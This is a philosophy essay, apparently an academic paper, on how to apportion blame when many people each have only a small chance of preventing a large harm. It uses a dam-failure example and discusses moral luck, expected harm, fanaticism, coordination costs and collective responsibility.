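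Critics who accept moral luck think that results can also affect the degree of blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their arguments. Michael Moore notes that we resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka holds that a person is blameworthy only if she could have avoided blame altogether, but that once she takes an unjustified gamble, she may deserve more blame if it goes badly. Each resident could have avoided all blame by going to the dam. Those who stayed home gambled with the town's safety and the dam failed, so on Otsuka's view they are more to blame than people who stayed home in the next valley, where the dam held.

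Robert Hartman compares three would-be murderers with the same plan. One sneezes and can't pull the trigger, another fires but her bullet hits a bird, and the third kills her victim. Hartman thinks the one who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who hit the bird. He argues that if luck can make that difference, it should also be able to make the one who hit the bird less blameworthy than the killer. Opponents reject his premise and reply that the one who sneezed is no less blameworthy than the others.

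Matthew Talbert argues, on the other side, that neither a person's causal contribution nor the outcome affects her degree of blame, though they may affect what she is to blame for. Suppose that two assassins shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. In another case, it takes both shots to kill him. Theories of causation differ on which case involves the larger contribution from each assassin, but nobody who switched theories would change her mind about how blameworthy the assassins were. Talbert's argument applies well to the residents, and it would explain how Sartorio could disagree with Gunnemyr and Touborg about causation and still reach much the same verdict about blame.

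Even if Moore and Otsuka are right, they don't help the graded view much. They make blame depend partly on the outcome, and the town was destroyed. Their arguments would therefore increase the residents' blame, and they give no reason to think that blame shrinks in proportion to the chance of success.

### Trying and failing

A resident who works through the night as well as anyone could deserves no blame if the dam still fails, and the formula correctly gives her a score of zero. But the formula doesn't measure praise. Kant wrote that a good will that achieved nothing despite its greatest efforts would still shine like a jewel. It would be wrong to extend the formula in the obvious way, by making praise proportional to how far she lowered the probability of a breach, because she would then deserve only 2% of the praise due to someone who did the same night's work and was certain to succeed.

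We usually admire people more for working against poor odds, and thresholds explain why. A resident who comes when her chance of success is 2% has a threshold of 2% or less, so she must care a great deal. If she comes when her chance is 90%, we learn only that her threshold is no higher than 90%. By the same reasoning, refusing reflects less badly on her when her chance is low.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, defends the more general claim that praise and blame depend partly on how difficult an act is and how much sacrifice it requires. Gwen Bradford thinks that an activity is difficult if it takes intense effort. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, argues that there is another kind of difficulty, which is a low probability of success. Carrying furniture downstairs is hard because it takes a lot of effort, but it isn't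 difficult in this second sense, because most people who try it succeed.

Von Kriegstein illustrates the difference between effort and low odds with Peter, a dying boy whose parents have promised to grant him any wish. He asks his father to chop down the tree outside his window and make a bonfire of it, which will be exhausting but is well within his father's ability. He asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. Neither parent does what he asks. The low odds plausibly reduce his mother's responsibility for breaking her promise, but the effort doesn't reduce his father's.

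The dam case combines the two wishes. Going to the dam and working until morning is like chopping down the tree, since anyone willing can do it. Saving the dam is like hitting the home runs. Low odds excuse a resident who worked all night and failed, just as they excuse Peter's mother if she played as well as she could. But they would be a poor excuse if she had skipped the game because she was unlikely to hit a home run, and they are a poor excuse for the fifty residents, who did not try to save the dam.

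Using probability to measure difficulty has complications. Von Kriegstein suggests asking how likely an adult of average abilities would be to fail. That helps explain why a brilliant footballer's goals are great achievements even when they come easily, which is von Kriegstein's main interest. The paper takes no position on degrees of responsibility. For blame, a person's own abilities seem more relevant. An engineer who had a 40% chance of saving the dam can't excuse herself by pointing out that most people would have had a 2% chance.

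The relevant probability must also be the chance of success if she tries. Nelkin imagines Drew, who must make a great effort to refuse another drink but has so much willpower that the odds are 99 to 1 that she will refuse. Nelkin concludes that probabilities can't capture this kind of difficulty, and von Kriegstein agrees but regards effort as a separate kind of difficulty. The resident's case can be the reverse of Drew's. If she is so lazy that she has only a 1% chance of getting out of bed, her overall chance of saving the dam is 0.02%. It would be absurd for her laziness to make her a hundred times less blameworthy.

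### Difficulty that comes from one's own attitudes

Hartford argues that difficulty reduces blame only to the extent that it casts doubt on whether the person cared too little. This would explain why a lazy person has no excuse for not getting up, even though they do find it difficult. Suppose you promised to go to a friend's piano recital. If you miss it because of a massive snowstorm, you may still have cared enough about your friend. If you miss it on a warm, clear evening because you find it tiresome to make an effort for your friends, your friend would blame you for the very reluctance that made it difficult to go.

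Philip Swenson's proposal shows what can happen without this distinction. He wants to make moral opportunity fair, so that nobody is better or worse off for having faced a test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone who is 90% likely to rescue a drowning child would get 10 units of praise for doing so and 90 units of blame for not doing so. Her expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as for someone who never encounters one. By the same arithmetic, a resident who was 10% likely to get up would deserve only 10 units of blame for staying in bed. That seems reasonable if she was unlikely to get up because she was ill, but not if she was unlikely to because she is selfish.

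Hartford discusses an example that Nelkin uses against explaining blame entirely by quality of will. A party guest who is drunk through no fault of her own gleefully reveals a scandalous secret. She wants to embarrass someone, but her better nature would have stopped her if she had been sober. Nelkin thinks that the act shows as much ill will as it would have if she had been sober, but that she is less to blame because it was harder for her to keep quiet. Hartford replies that this difficulty is no excuse so far as it came from her malice, but is a partial excuse so far as it came from the drink, because the drink magnified a small part of her character.

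The reply is plausible, but we can seldom tell how much each source contributed to a person's difficulty. A resident might struggle to get up partly because she has taken a sleeping pill for a bad back and partly because she dislikes the people in the lower town. Even she may not know which mattered more.

Sometimes a person's circumstances also produce the bad attitude. Hartford compares Felix, a kind man in nineteenth-century England who absorbs his society's view that homosexuality should be punished, with Sammy, a present-day American who knows the case for gay rights but is too disdainful to consider it. Both would find it hard to think differently, but Hartford thinks this reduces only Felix's blame. A resident who had heard all her life that nobody can save a failing dam would be a little like Felix, while one who seized on the saying because it let her go back to sleep would be more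 like Sammy.

### Trying hard enough

We can tell little from the outcome about how hard a resident tried, so we need another standard. Kant's good will requires "the summoning of all means insofar as they are in our control", which is more than we normally ask of people. Hartford, following Gideon Rosen, points out that basic decency requires much less than saintliness, so Bob could refuse to die for Tom and still care about him enough.

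How much effort is enough depends on a person's relationships and roles. In the film *Force Majeure*, Tomas runs from an avalanche, leaving his wife and children behind. Hartford thinks his wife has grounds to resent him but would have none to resent a waiter who ran. Many people also blamed the captain of the *Costa Concordia* for escaping in a lifeboat while passengers were still aboard. Similarly, we would expect more of the official in charge of the dam than of a visitor to the town, though losing a night's sleep would be a small sacrifice for either.

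On the graded view, the difference between a real effort and a token one has surprisingly little effect on blame. Suppose a resident's 2% chance of success builds up evenly over eight hours, at 0.25 percentage points an hour. If she never comes, her score is 0.02. If she leaves after an hour because she is bored, it is 0.0175, and if she works until morning, it is zero. Refusing to help and doing everything possible therefore differ by only two hundredths of full blame.

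A more informative question is what someone who knew the odds and cared enough about the people below the dam would have done. We can check the resident's answer against how she treats long shots that matter to her. If she would spend a night searching for her lost dog with a 2% chance of finding it, she can't say that a 2% chance is never worth a night's sleep. We allow people to favour their own dogs, but that doesn't justify doing less for a town than for a dog.

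Caring and working hard may not be enough to avoid blame, however. Clarke, in *Accounting for Failure*, rejects the idea that blame always requires a bad attitude. In one case, Marie, an experienced and conscientious engineer, misjudges very clear evidence and keeps a bridge open during a stress test. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian. Clarke thinks Marie is to blame because she was well able to judge correctly and nothing excuses her mistake. He doesn't extend this to clumsiness, such as dropping a vase. On his view, a devoted resident who worked all night but forgot to open a relief valve might be to blame for forgetting, but not for letting a wet sandbag slip from her hands. A quality-of-will theorist would excuse both mistakes if she cared as much as she should. On either view, the low odds of saving the dam don't excuse neglecting an easy part of the work.

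All this assumes that the residents should have tried. Nobody has to give up a night's sleep for a 2% chance of saving an empty shed, and declining doesn't show a lack of concern for anyone. A resident who acts only when her chance of success is at least 3% might say the same about the town. Whether she can decently say so depends on how much a 2% chance of saving a thousand people is worth.

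## Small chances of preventing very large harms

A resident who will go to the dam only if she has at least a 3% chance of saving it thinks a night's sleep is worth more than a 2% chance of saving a thousand people. One way to judge that trade is by *expected harm*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a breach would kill all 1,000 townspeople, lowering its probability by 2 percentage points prevents 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths, or saves 20 *expected lives*. This number is an average over many such nights, because her work would save everybody on about one night in fifty and nobody on the rest.

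The table gives the expected lives for each version of the example. The last column divides what all fifty residents could achieve by fifty.

| Version | One resident, given what she expects of the others | All fifty together | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if she expects nobody else | 20 | 636 | about 13 |
| A, if she expects all the others | about 7 | 636 | about 13 |
| B, if she thinks each of the others is 20% likely to come | about 0.000002 | 1,000 | 20 |
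| C, whatever she expects | 1 | 50 | 1 |

In version A, a resident who expects to work alone gives up 20 expected lives for a night's sleep, which looks like more than a slight failing. In version C she gives up one, as many as if she had stayed in bed when she could certainly have saved a stranger. Most of us would think very badly of someone who let the stranger die. To see why a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 people is comparable to a certain rescue of one, suppose a thousand towns each had a dam like the one in version C, and one person in each town went out to work on it. On average they would save one town of 1,000 people, or one life for each night's sleep lost.

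If she refuses in version B, the expected loss is about two millionths of a life. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use, her night's work would do about $17.50 worth of good, and a decent person could decline to do it.

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so the graded view's ranking stays the same. But in versions A and C, the residents may no longer be only slightly to blame. Letting a thousand people die for a night's sleep, when one could certainly have saved them, would be monstrous, and 2% of the blame for that may be a lot. Someone could therefore accept that blame is proportional to the chance of success and still deny that the residents' blame is slight. In version B, their blame would still be slight, because two billionths of even an enormous amount of blame is next to nothing.

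### Thresholds and averages

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances of affecting very many people. He used voting as an example. Suppose a vote has one chance in 100 million of deciding an election, and the better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is then twice what the average citizen stands to gain. Richard Yetter Chappell calls ignoring such chances "rounding to zero" in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021).

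Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, extends the argument to cases like version B, where most contributions change nothing and a few change a great deal. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken probably has no effect on how many chickens the farms raise. But she has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken raised and slaughtered. She doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because if it holds *T* chickens, she has one chance in *T* of triggering an order for *T* more, and the expected effect is still one chicken.

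Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the total number of chickens sold, not on whether she is the 25th to buy one. If the butcher sells exactly 50 chickens in a day, every customer makes a difference, because without her purchase he would have ordered one crate fewer. If he sells 67, no customer does, not even the one who bought the 50th, because he would have ordered the same number of crates after 66 sales. The dam in version B works the same way. If exactly 30 residents come, each of them is *pivotal*, meaning that the outcome would have been different without her, but none of them is pivotal if 31 come.

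Suppose a resident in version B has no idea how willing her neighbours are, and regards every number from 0 to 49 as equally likely to turn up. She has one chance in 50 that exactly 29 others will come, so by going she would save 20 expected lives. That equals both the average in the table and what a lone worker can do in version A. Her chance is therefore tiny in the original example because she thinks she knows roughly how many neighbours will come, and that the number is nowhere near 29, not because the threshold is 30.

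### Knowing that the threshold is far away

Kagan accepts that such knowledge can make a difference. Suppose a shopper has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. She then knows that her purchase will not affect the butcher's order, so the argument from expected harm no longer counts against it.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that real people are often closer to this shopper's position than Kagan supposes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so crossing that threshold would mean 5,000 more shirts. A purchase would have an expected effect of one more shirt only if it had about one chance in 5,000 of being the one that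 takes sales past 18,000. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history knows that the chance is far lower. His unsold stock is a *buffer*, which makes production less sensitive to what any one customer does, and Budolfson thinks the meat industry is full of buffers too.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. To conclude that her own effect is negligible, a shopper would need to know roughly where the threshold is and how many other people will buy, and hardly anyone knows this about the world market in chickens. The argument also doesn't require the expected effect to be as large as the average effect. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, a purchase that adds one hundredth of a chicken to production is still not worth making. But Hedden thinks voters are different, because they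 can learn from polls how close an election is.

Chappell adds, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that Budolfson's reasoning works only while people's behaviour stays predictable. Someone thinking of changing her habits for moral reasons should consider that many others may be thinking of doing the same.

The resident in version B resembles Richard's customer, since she expects about ten neighbours and the dam needs thirty workers. But Richard has years of sales records, while she has no record of how her neighbours behave when a dam is failing. They face the same danger she does, so they are presumably also wondering whether to go. If her forecast carries the 1% doubt described earlier, she gives up slightly more than one expected life by not going, instead of two millionths of a life. The judgment that she is only slightly to blame in version B therefore holds only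 if she had good grounds for being nearly certain of her forecast.

### Contributions that seem to change nothing

Kagan's argument also assumes that at some point a single contribution changes the outcome. Parfit's case of the harmless torturers challenges this assumption. In Kagan's version, each of a thousand people controls a switch that slightly increases the current running through a victim. The victim is in agony when every switch is on, but he can never feel the difference that one more switch makes. If no single switch makes his pain worse, then no one has even a small chance of crossing a threshold, because there isn't one.

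Kagan responds that the case is impossible. If the victim were asked after each switch whether he is in pain, he would answer no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must therefore change at some point, and the switch that changed it made a difference he could feel. In 2011 Julia Nefsky objected that this argument deals too quickly with an ancient paradox, the sorites. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing them all does. Few people regard this as a simple proof that one particular grain makes the difference, so it is unclear why the same reasoning should prove that one particular switch does.

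Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, agrees with Nefsky that the challenge is serious. Each colour patch in a row may look just like the next while the two ends look quite different, and pain may be similar. Hedden tries to defend Kagan's conclusion with a different argument. Two pains that a victim can't tell apart need not be equal, just as two people's heights may differ by less than anyone can measure. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it isn't. So at least one switch makes the pain worse, even if the victim can't say which. Hedden's reply seems right to me only if pain can increase by an amount the sufferer can't notice, and not everyone will accept that.

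The dam example doesn't depend on settling this, because the dam either holds or breaks, and people either live or die. Cullity (2019) makes the same observation about deaths from global warming in *Climate harms*.

A related doubt does apply to version C, which is whether one worker among fifty can change the probability of a breach. The philosophers Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong find it implausible that adding one molecule of oil to an engine makes a part less likely to fail. Chappell answers them in *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022). Suppose that a drop of 10²³ molecules lowers the probability of failure by 1/100. If the molecules are added one at a time, at least one must lower it by 1/10²⁵ or more, since otherwise the steps could not add up to the total. Likewise, if fifty workers lower the probability of a breach by 5 percentage points, at least one of them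 must lower it by 0.1 points or more when she joins the others. The first to arrive might achieve nothing because it takes two people to lift a beam, but then someone who arrives later must achieve more than the average. We can't tell from the argument which worker that is. A resident who knew that she would be alone, and that one person could do nothing, would still have an excuse.

Nefsky has since argued, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), that an act can make progress towards a result even if it would not by itself change the outcome. An eleventh worker in version B would bring the number closer to thirty. If that counts as helping, her reason to go was stronger than the expected number of lives saved would imply.

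### From the reason ignored to the blame deserved

Expected lives measure how strong a reason a resident had to go to the dam. Showing that she acted wrongly in staying at home, and that she deserves a particular amount of blame, requires further argument. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Budolfson quotes, goes straight from expected harm to blame. He supposes that the chicken industry reacts only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and asks whether a one in 10,000 chance is "small enough to render your continued consumption of chicken blameless". He answers no because the harm at risk is enormous, since 10,000 people eat 250,000 chickens a year. The arithmetic shows that the habit has a large expected harm, but whether a person is blameless for it also depends on what she knew and why she carried on.

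Kagan is more cautious. He explains in a note that he says consequentialism "condemns" acts with bad expected results, and deliberately avoids the word "wrong", because most such acts turn out to do no harm. So even a strong reason based on expected harm may not prove that someone acted wrongly, and people who act wrongly aren't always to blame, as the case of the pilot with the locked controls showed.

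Cullity comes closer to measuring fault. Someone who dumps toxic waste near a town may be reckless even if the waste never reaches the water supply. Cullity measures how great the failure is by multiplying the badness of the possible effects by their probability. By a deliberately conservative calculation, the lifetime emissions of a person in a rich country carry an expected harm of about a quarter of a death and 290 other serious effects, which the person could offset for about $500 a year. But Cullity adds a separate factor, the person's degree of responsibility for whatever harm results. If my noise contributes to the stress that leads a violent man to attack somebody, the attack is mainly his responsibility, which affects how much trouble I should have to take to be quiet.

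The residents can't make much use of this factor. They didn't weaken the dam, so their reason for going is to help people in danger, and Cullity accepts that a person can have a duty to prevent a large harm with little sacrifice even if she bears no responsibility for it. Still, Cullity is asking when an act is wrong, and two acts with the same expected harm can deserve different amounts of blame. Nefsky's example in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* illustrates this. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and hardly ever drives, but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to go hiking. One of Green's trips may produce as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's, and give her as much pleasure. Nefsky argues that expected utility therefore can't explain what each woman ought to do, since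 by that standard either both trips are wrong or neither is. The example is also a problem for anyone who equates blame with expected harm, because only Lavish's drive is part of a life in which she never considers the climate.

We need a further premise to get from expected lives to a degree of blame. Few people think letting a thousand people die is a thousand times as blameworthy as letting one die, so few would accept the simplest premise, that blame is proportional to expected lives. Suppose instead that blame grows as the cube root of the number of deaths, so that letting a thousand die is ten times as blameworthy as letting one die. A resident in version A who takes 2% of the blame for a thousand deaths then gets 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, a fifth of the blame for letting one person die. If we apply the cube root to the 20 expected lives she gave up, she gets about 2.7, more than thirteen times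 as much. In version C the two methods give 0.01 and 1. Whether these residents are slightly to blame therefore depends on which method we use, and the probabilities don't determine that.

The second method fits better with the idea that blame reflects how little a person cares. A resident who knowingly gives up 20 expected lives for a night's sleep shows what she will let happen to others for a small benefit to herself. Giving up two millionths of a life shows almost nothing about how much she cares, because someone who cared as much as she should might do the same. If that idea is right, residents who understood the odds in versions A and C deserve considerable blame for staying at home. A resident who honestly rounded 0.1% down to zero deserves less, though she had good reason to think harder with a thousand lives at stake.

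The premise concerns how much she is to blame for refusing, not whether she is also to blame for the deaths. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, would settle the second question by asking whether her poor quality of will towards the victims was one of the causes of their deaths.

### One chance in a billion

About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is worth eight expected lives, eight times as many as a resident can expect to save in version C. If expected lives measure the strength of a reason, a person who ignores such a chance for a night's sleep ignores a very strong reason, and it seems to follow that she is gravely to blame.

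Many people find this hard to believe, and it gets harder to believe as the numbers grow. Suppose a resident in version A is on her way to the dam when a stranger tells her that if she goes home and hums all night, she will save 10²⁰ people in another galaxy. She thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that this is true. Humming would then save 100,000 expected lives, and repairing the dam would save 20, so if she goes to the dam, she ignores a much stronger reason to go home and hum. Nobody would blame her for that. If she thought the story less likely, the stranger could raise the number of people she would save. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it lets tiny probabilities of vast benefits outweigh everything else.

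One remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, because such a man doesn't worry about it. A cut-off would excuse the resident for ignoring the stranger, and anyone who ignored a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world. It would not excuse the residents in versions A and C, since even the 0.1% chance in version C is ten times Buffon's cut-off, which is itself high for a cut-off.

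The main reply is that any cut-off leads to choices that are at least as strange. With a cut-off of one in a billion, a chance slightly below it of saving eight billion people counts for nothing, while a chance slightly above it of saving one person still counts. Making the cut-off gradual doesn't remove the difficulty. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who avoids fanaticism must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower probability of a benefit, no matter how much larger the benefit becomes, or have preferences that don't form a consistent ranking. Hedden, like most defenders of expected value, counts every probability, however small.

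Whether a chance falls below a cut-off also depends on how we divide up what a person does. In version A, a resident's 2% chance is spread over eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, so each second of work contributes about 0.7 in a million. If she may ignore any chance below one in a million, she may skip every second of work, which means she may never start. The obvious answer is to apply the cut-off to the whole night's work.

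The source of the probability also matters. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and a device that could deflect it has a nine-digit code that nobody knows. Anyone who types in a code has exactly one chance in a billion of getting it right. Someone who can't be bothered to spend ten seconds trying seems seriously at fault, even though the chance is no better than the one that sounded negligible before. The resident's estimate of one in 10¹⁵ for the stranger's story has no such basis. For all she knows, humming is as likely to kill those people as to save them, in which case the expected benefit is zero. Nefsky similarly argues that although a car journey might cause a distant storm through the butterfly effect, it might equally prevent one, so the chances cancel out. Someone who ignores an estimate that has no basis shows no lack of concern for anybody, so we can decline to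 blame her without adopting a cut-off.

The asteroid case also shows why ignoring tiny chances can be disastrous when many people do it. A billion people each typing in a different code would be certain to succeed, but if each ignored her chance as too small to matter, everyone would die. Applying the cut-off to a whole night's work instead of a single second solved the resident's problem in version A, but it is not obvious why we should apply it to only one person's work. In version B, each resident's chance is far below Buffon's cut-off, but together the fifty could have saved the town for certain.

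## What the participants could have done together

In version B, the scores of all fifty residents add up to less than a ten-millionth of full blame, although any thirty of them could have saved the town. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in their earlier version of the overfishing example, in which the fish stocks collapse if more than a couple of fishermen overfish. As the number of fishermen grows and their expected catch further exceeds what the lake can bear, one man's restraint is less likely to have helped, so each man's score falls even though the overfishing is worse.

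Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it "somewhat disconcerting" that each of N fishermen with similar catches could score well below 1/N. In Friedenberg and Halpern's version, with 100 fishermen, an equal share of the blame would be 0.01, but each man scores close to zero. Blame for a shared harm may not divide equally, but here nearly all of it is missing. This happens because the formula, when scoring each fisherman, treats the behaviour of the other 99 as a fixed part of his circumstances.

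Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the fishermen as if they were a single agent. One person who owned all the boats could have limited the catch, so the fishermen as a group would score close to 1. But a hundred fishermen would first have to reach an agreement and then keep to it, which might be hard. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure takes the difficulty of coordinating into account.

### Scoring the group

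They start with the ways in which the group could have coordinated. The fishermen might have fined anyone who overfished, installed sensors to monitor each man's catch, or lobbied politicians for a legal limit. A plan doesn't have to be certain to work. Sensors, for instance, might only make each man less likely to overfish. For any plan, the group's score is:

max(0, P(harm without the plan) − P(harm with the plan)) × (N − extra cost) / N

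As in the individual formula, N sets how much costs count. The extra cost is mainly the *coordination cost*, which is what it would take for the participants to agree on a joint plan and carry it out. If several plans were possible, the group gets the score of the highest-scoring plan. A plan counts if the group could have carried it out, whether or not the members wanted to, so a fisherman can't defend the group by pointing out that nobody wanted to agree.

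The table ignores cost and compares a night on which nobody goes to the dam with one on which all fifty go.

| Version | One resident | All fifty as a group |
|---|---|---|
| A, if she expects nobody else | 0.02 | about 0.64 |
| B, if she thinks each of the others is 20% likely to come | less than 0.000000002 | 1, or nearly 1 if a few might not turn up |
| C, whatever she expects | 0.001 | 0.05 |

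Version B now comes out worst instead of best, which fits, because only in that version could the residents have guaranteed the town's survival. The scores depend on what would have happened without a plan. In version A, if each resident had been 20% likely to go anyway, a breach would have been about 82% likely instead of certain. The group's score would then be about 0.45, because coordination would have made less difference.

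In version C, the group's score is fifty times a single resident's, but still only 0.05. Considering the residents as a group removes the excuse that nobody else was coming, but not the excuse that the dam was almost past saving, since one person in charge of fifty obedient workers would also have failed 95 times in 100. If the residents in version C deserve a lot of blame, it must be because 50 expected lives were at stake or because their refusal shows how little they cared, since they would probably have failed even together.

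We also can't tell from a high group score how much blame any one member deserves. Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

### When coordination is difficult

If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating them may cost so much that the group's score falls almost to zero. The same can happen at the dam. Suppose that in version B a lost night's sleep costs 1, N is 500, and the telephone calls needed to assemble thirty workers cost a total of 5. The extra cost is then 35, and the group scores 465/500 = 0.93. If the lines are down and somebody would have to cross floodwater in the dark to reach the others, at a cost of 450 instead of 5, the extra cost rises to 480 and the score falls to 0.04. Neighbours therefore have an excuse if they couldn't safely contact one another, but hardly any if they felt awkward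 about ringing late at night.

In version B of the dam example, low expectations of the neighbours reduced a resident's individual score to almost nothing. On the group measure, low expectations can raise the score, at least until they are so low that organising would be useless too. This is because organising people makes more difference when they are less likely to act unprompted. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven. A member who votes no thinks that each of the other six is 60% likely to vote yes, and that this would rise to 95% if all seven put pressure on one another. The pressure would make the bill about 45 percentage points more likely to pass, and after a deduction for cost the committee's score is 0.39. If she thinks the others start at 40%, the same pressure would add about 65 points, and the score rises to 0.56.

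Groups sometimes create their own coordination costs. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, discusses a case from the philosopher Sara Rachel Chant in which three gunmen stand in a triangle, each aiming at the next. They could save a nearby child from dying of thirst if each gave the last sip from his flask. Anyone who lowers his gun may get somebody shot, so Chant thinks that none of the three is individually responsible for the child's death, though they are responsible together. On Friedenberg and Halpern's formula, the danger of lowering the guns would excuse the group almost completely. Schmid replies that the failure is the gunmen's own because they chose to threaten each other instead of helping. That seems right, and the formula could reflect it by leaving out costs that a group has culpably imposed on itself. If a long feud about parking kept residents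 from working together, the feud would then not reduce their blame.

### Blaming a group that is not an organisation

The fifty residents have no chairman, no rules and no way of taking a vote. Some philosophers think it makes no sense to blame any group, organized or not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought only individuals can be guilty, and R. S. Downie argued that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. Stephanie Collins is more moderate. According to a review of her book *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks a group can have duties of its own only if its members share goals and a procedure for making decisions. Members of other groups still have duties, but they have them as individuals.

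Defenders of collective blame point out that we blame groups all the time. David Cooper adds that a club or a nation stays the same while its members change, so blaming it can't be the same as blaming particular people. Peter French notes that only a group can disband or lose a football match. These arguments work better for clubs than for the residents, because the residents are just fifty particular people.

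Virginia Held's 1970 article on "random collections" of people is more relevant. In Schmid's version of her main example, a few strangers on an underground train watch a bully beat up a defenceless passenger. He is stronger than any one of them, and although two could stop him, nobody acts. We would blame each passenger for not trying to get the others together, and Held thinks we would also hold the passengers responsible for failing to act as a group.

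One difficulty is saying who belongs to the group. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines someone trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. Every pair of people who didn't lift it is equally involved in the victim's death, including pairs who knew nothing about it. Torbjörn Tännsjö would allow us to punish groups for their causal involvement alone, as the law sometimes makes a manufacturer pay for damage regardless of fault. Petersson objects that such *strict liability* exists to compensate victims and prevent harm, and doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. He would limit the group to people who saw themselves as part of a unit that could act, and whose behaviour this attitude helps to explain.

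A resident could avoid meeting that condition by never thinking of her neighbours as "we". In Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), Petersson and Olle Blomberg remove this escape by requiring only that the members were *able* to look at the situation from the group's point of view and consider what they ought to do together. In a lecture with the same title as the earlier paper, Schmid (2017) also sets a standard that people can't escape by not thinking, since random collections are responsible if they should have known at the time what they should be doing. The residents meet both conditions if they knew who else could work on the dam and could have talked to them.

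Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, gives another test. An unorganised group can have an obligation if each member has a duty to be ready to do her part, and if that readiness would make it likely enough that the group will act. The residents in version B pass easily if each has such a duty, but that duty still needs explaining. Vuko Andrić, writing in the same collection as Blomberg and Petersson, warns that the members' duties can't come from the group's obligation, because they are supposed to explain it. Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, similarly objects that if no individual has a duty to contribute, it is unclear where a collective duty could come from.

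Fanciullo also uses an example to help explain why we are tempted to blame groups. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for 10,000 thirsty people in the desert. One pint more or less would make no noticeable difference to anybody, yet most of us feel that each person ought to pour. If we replace the other 9,999 people with a machine that is just as likely as they were to supply enough water, the feeling disappears. It also disappears if we imagine 9,999 separate machines, so Fanciullo doesn't think the reason is that there is now only one other contributor. The remaining explanation is that the other contributors were people.

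Suppose we make the same substitution at the dam, replacing the 49 neighbours with 49 automatic pumps. Each pump has a 20% chance of starting, and the dam holds if at least 30 of them run, or if 29 run and the resident comes too. Her chance of making a difference is as small as before, but now that is a good excuse for staying in bed. One explanation is that fifty people can form a group with a duty and pumps can't. A simpler one is that she could have talked to her neighbours. If she could have started the pumps with a switch by her bed, we would blame her for not pressing it, without saying that she and the pumps were a group. Much of what looks like blame for the group may therefore be blame for each member's failure to get the others to help.

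### Joining in and recruiting others

In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks argues that a person must contribute to a joint effort only if its prospects are good enough. Her contribution must raise the probability of success sufficiently, the overall probability must be high enough, and she must have adequate reason to believe both. These thresholds depend on what is at stake and how burdensome the effort is. People may stop looking for a child's teddy bear in a shopping centre after an hour's failed search, but stopping would be outrageous if the child herself were missing, even if the chance of finding her were the same. The low odds in version C therefore don't automatically excuse the residents, since a 5% chance of saving a thousand people may be well above the threshold.

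The account is more lenient towards people whose partners won't help. In one of Hindriks's examples, a dehydrated hiker will survive only if Aiko, Bartoli and Caleb all give her their remaining water. Aiko refuses, and nothing will change his mind. Hindriks thinks Bartoli and Caleb may then keep their water, because giving it up would be futile. Aiko must still give his, because the other two would do the same and the hiker would live.

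Aiko refuses because he believes the water would only prolong the hiker's suffering. If he is open to persuasion, and Bartoli is a doctor who knows that this belief is false, Bartoli has a duty to tell him. Hindriks calls this a duty to mobilise others, and it too depends on the prospect of success. For example, urging people to stop driving gas-guzzling cars for fun may be worthwhile if they already worry about the climate, but hopeless if they don't believe it is changing. Someone can therefore have a duty to recruit others even when her own contribution would be pointless for now.

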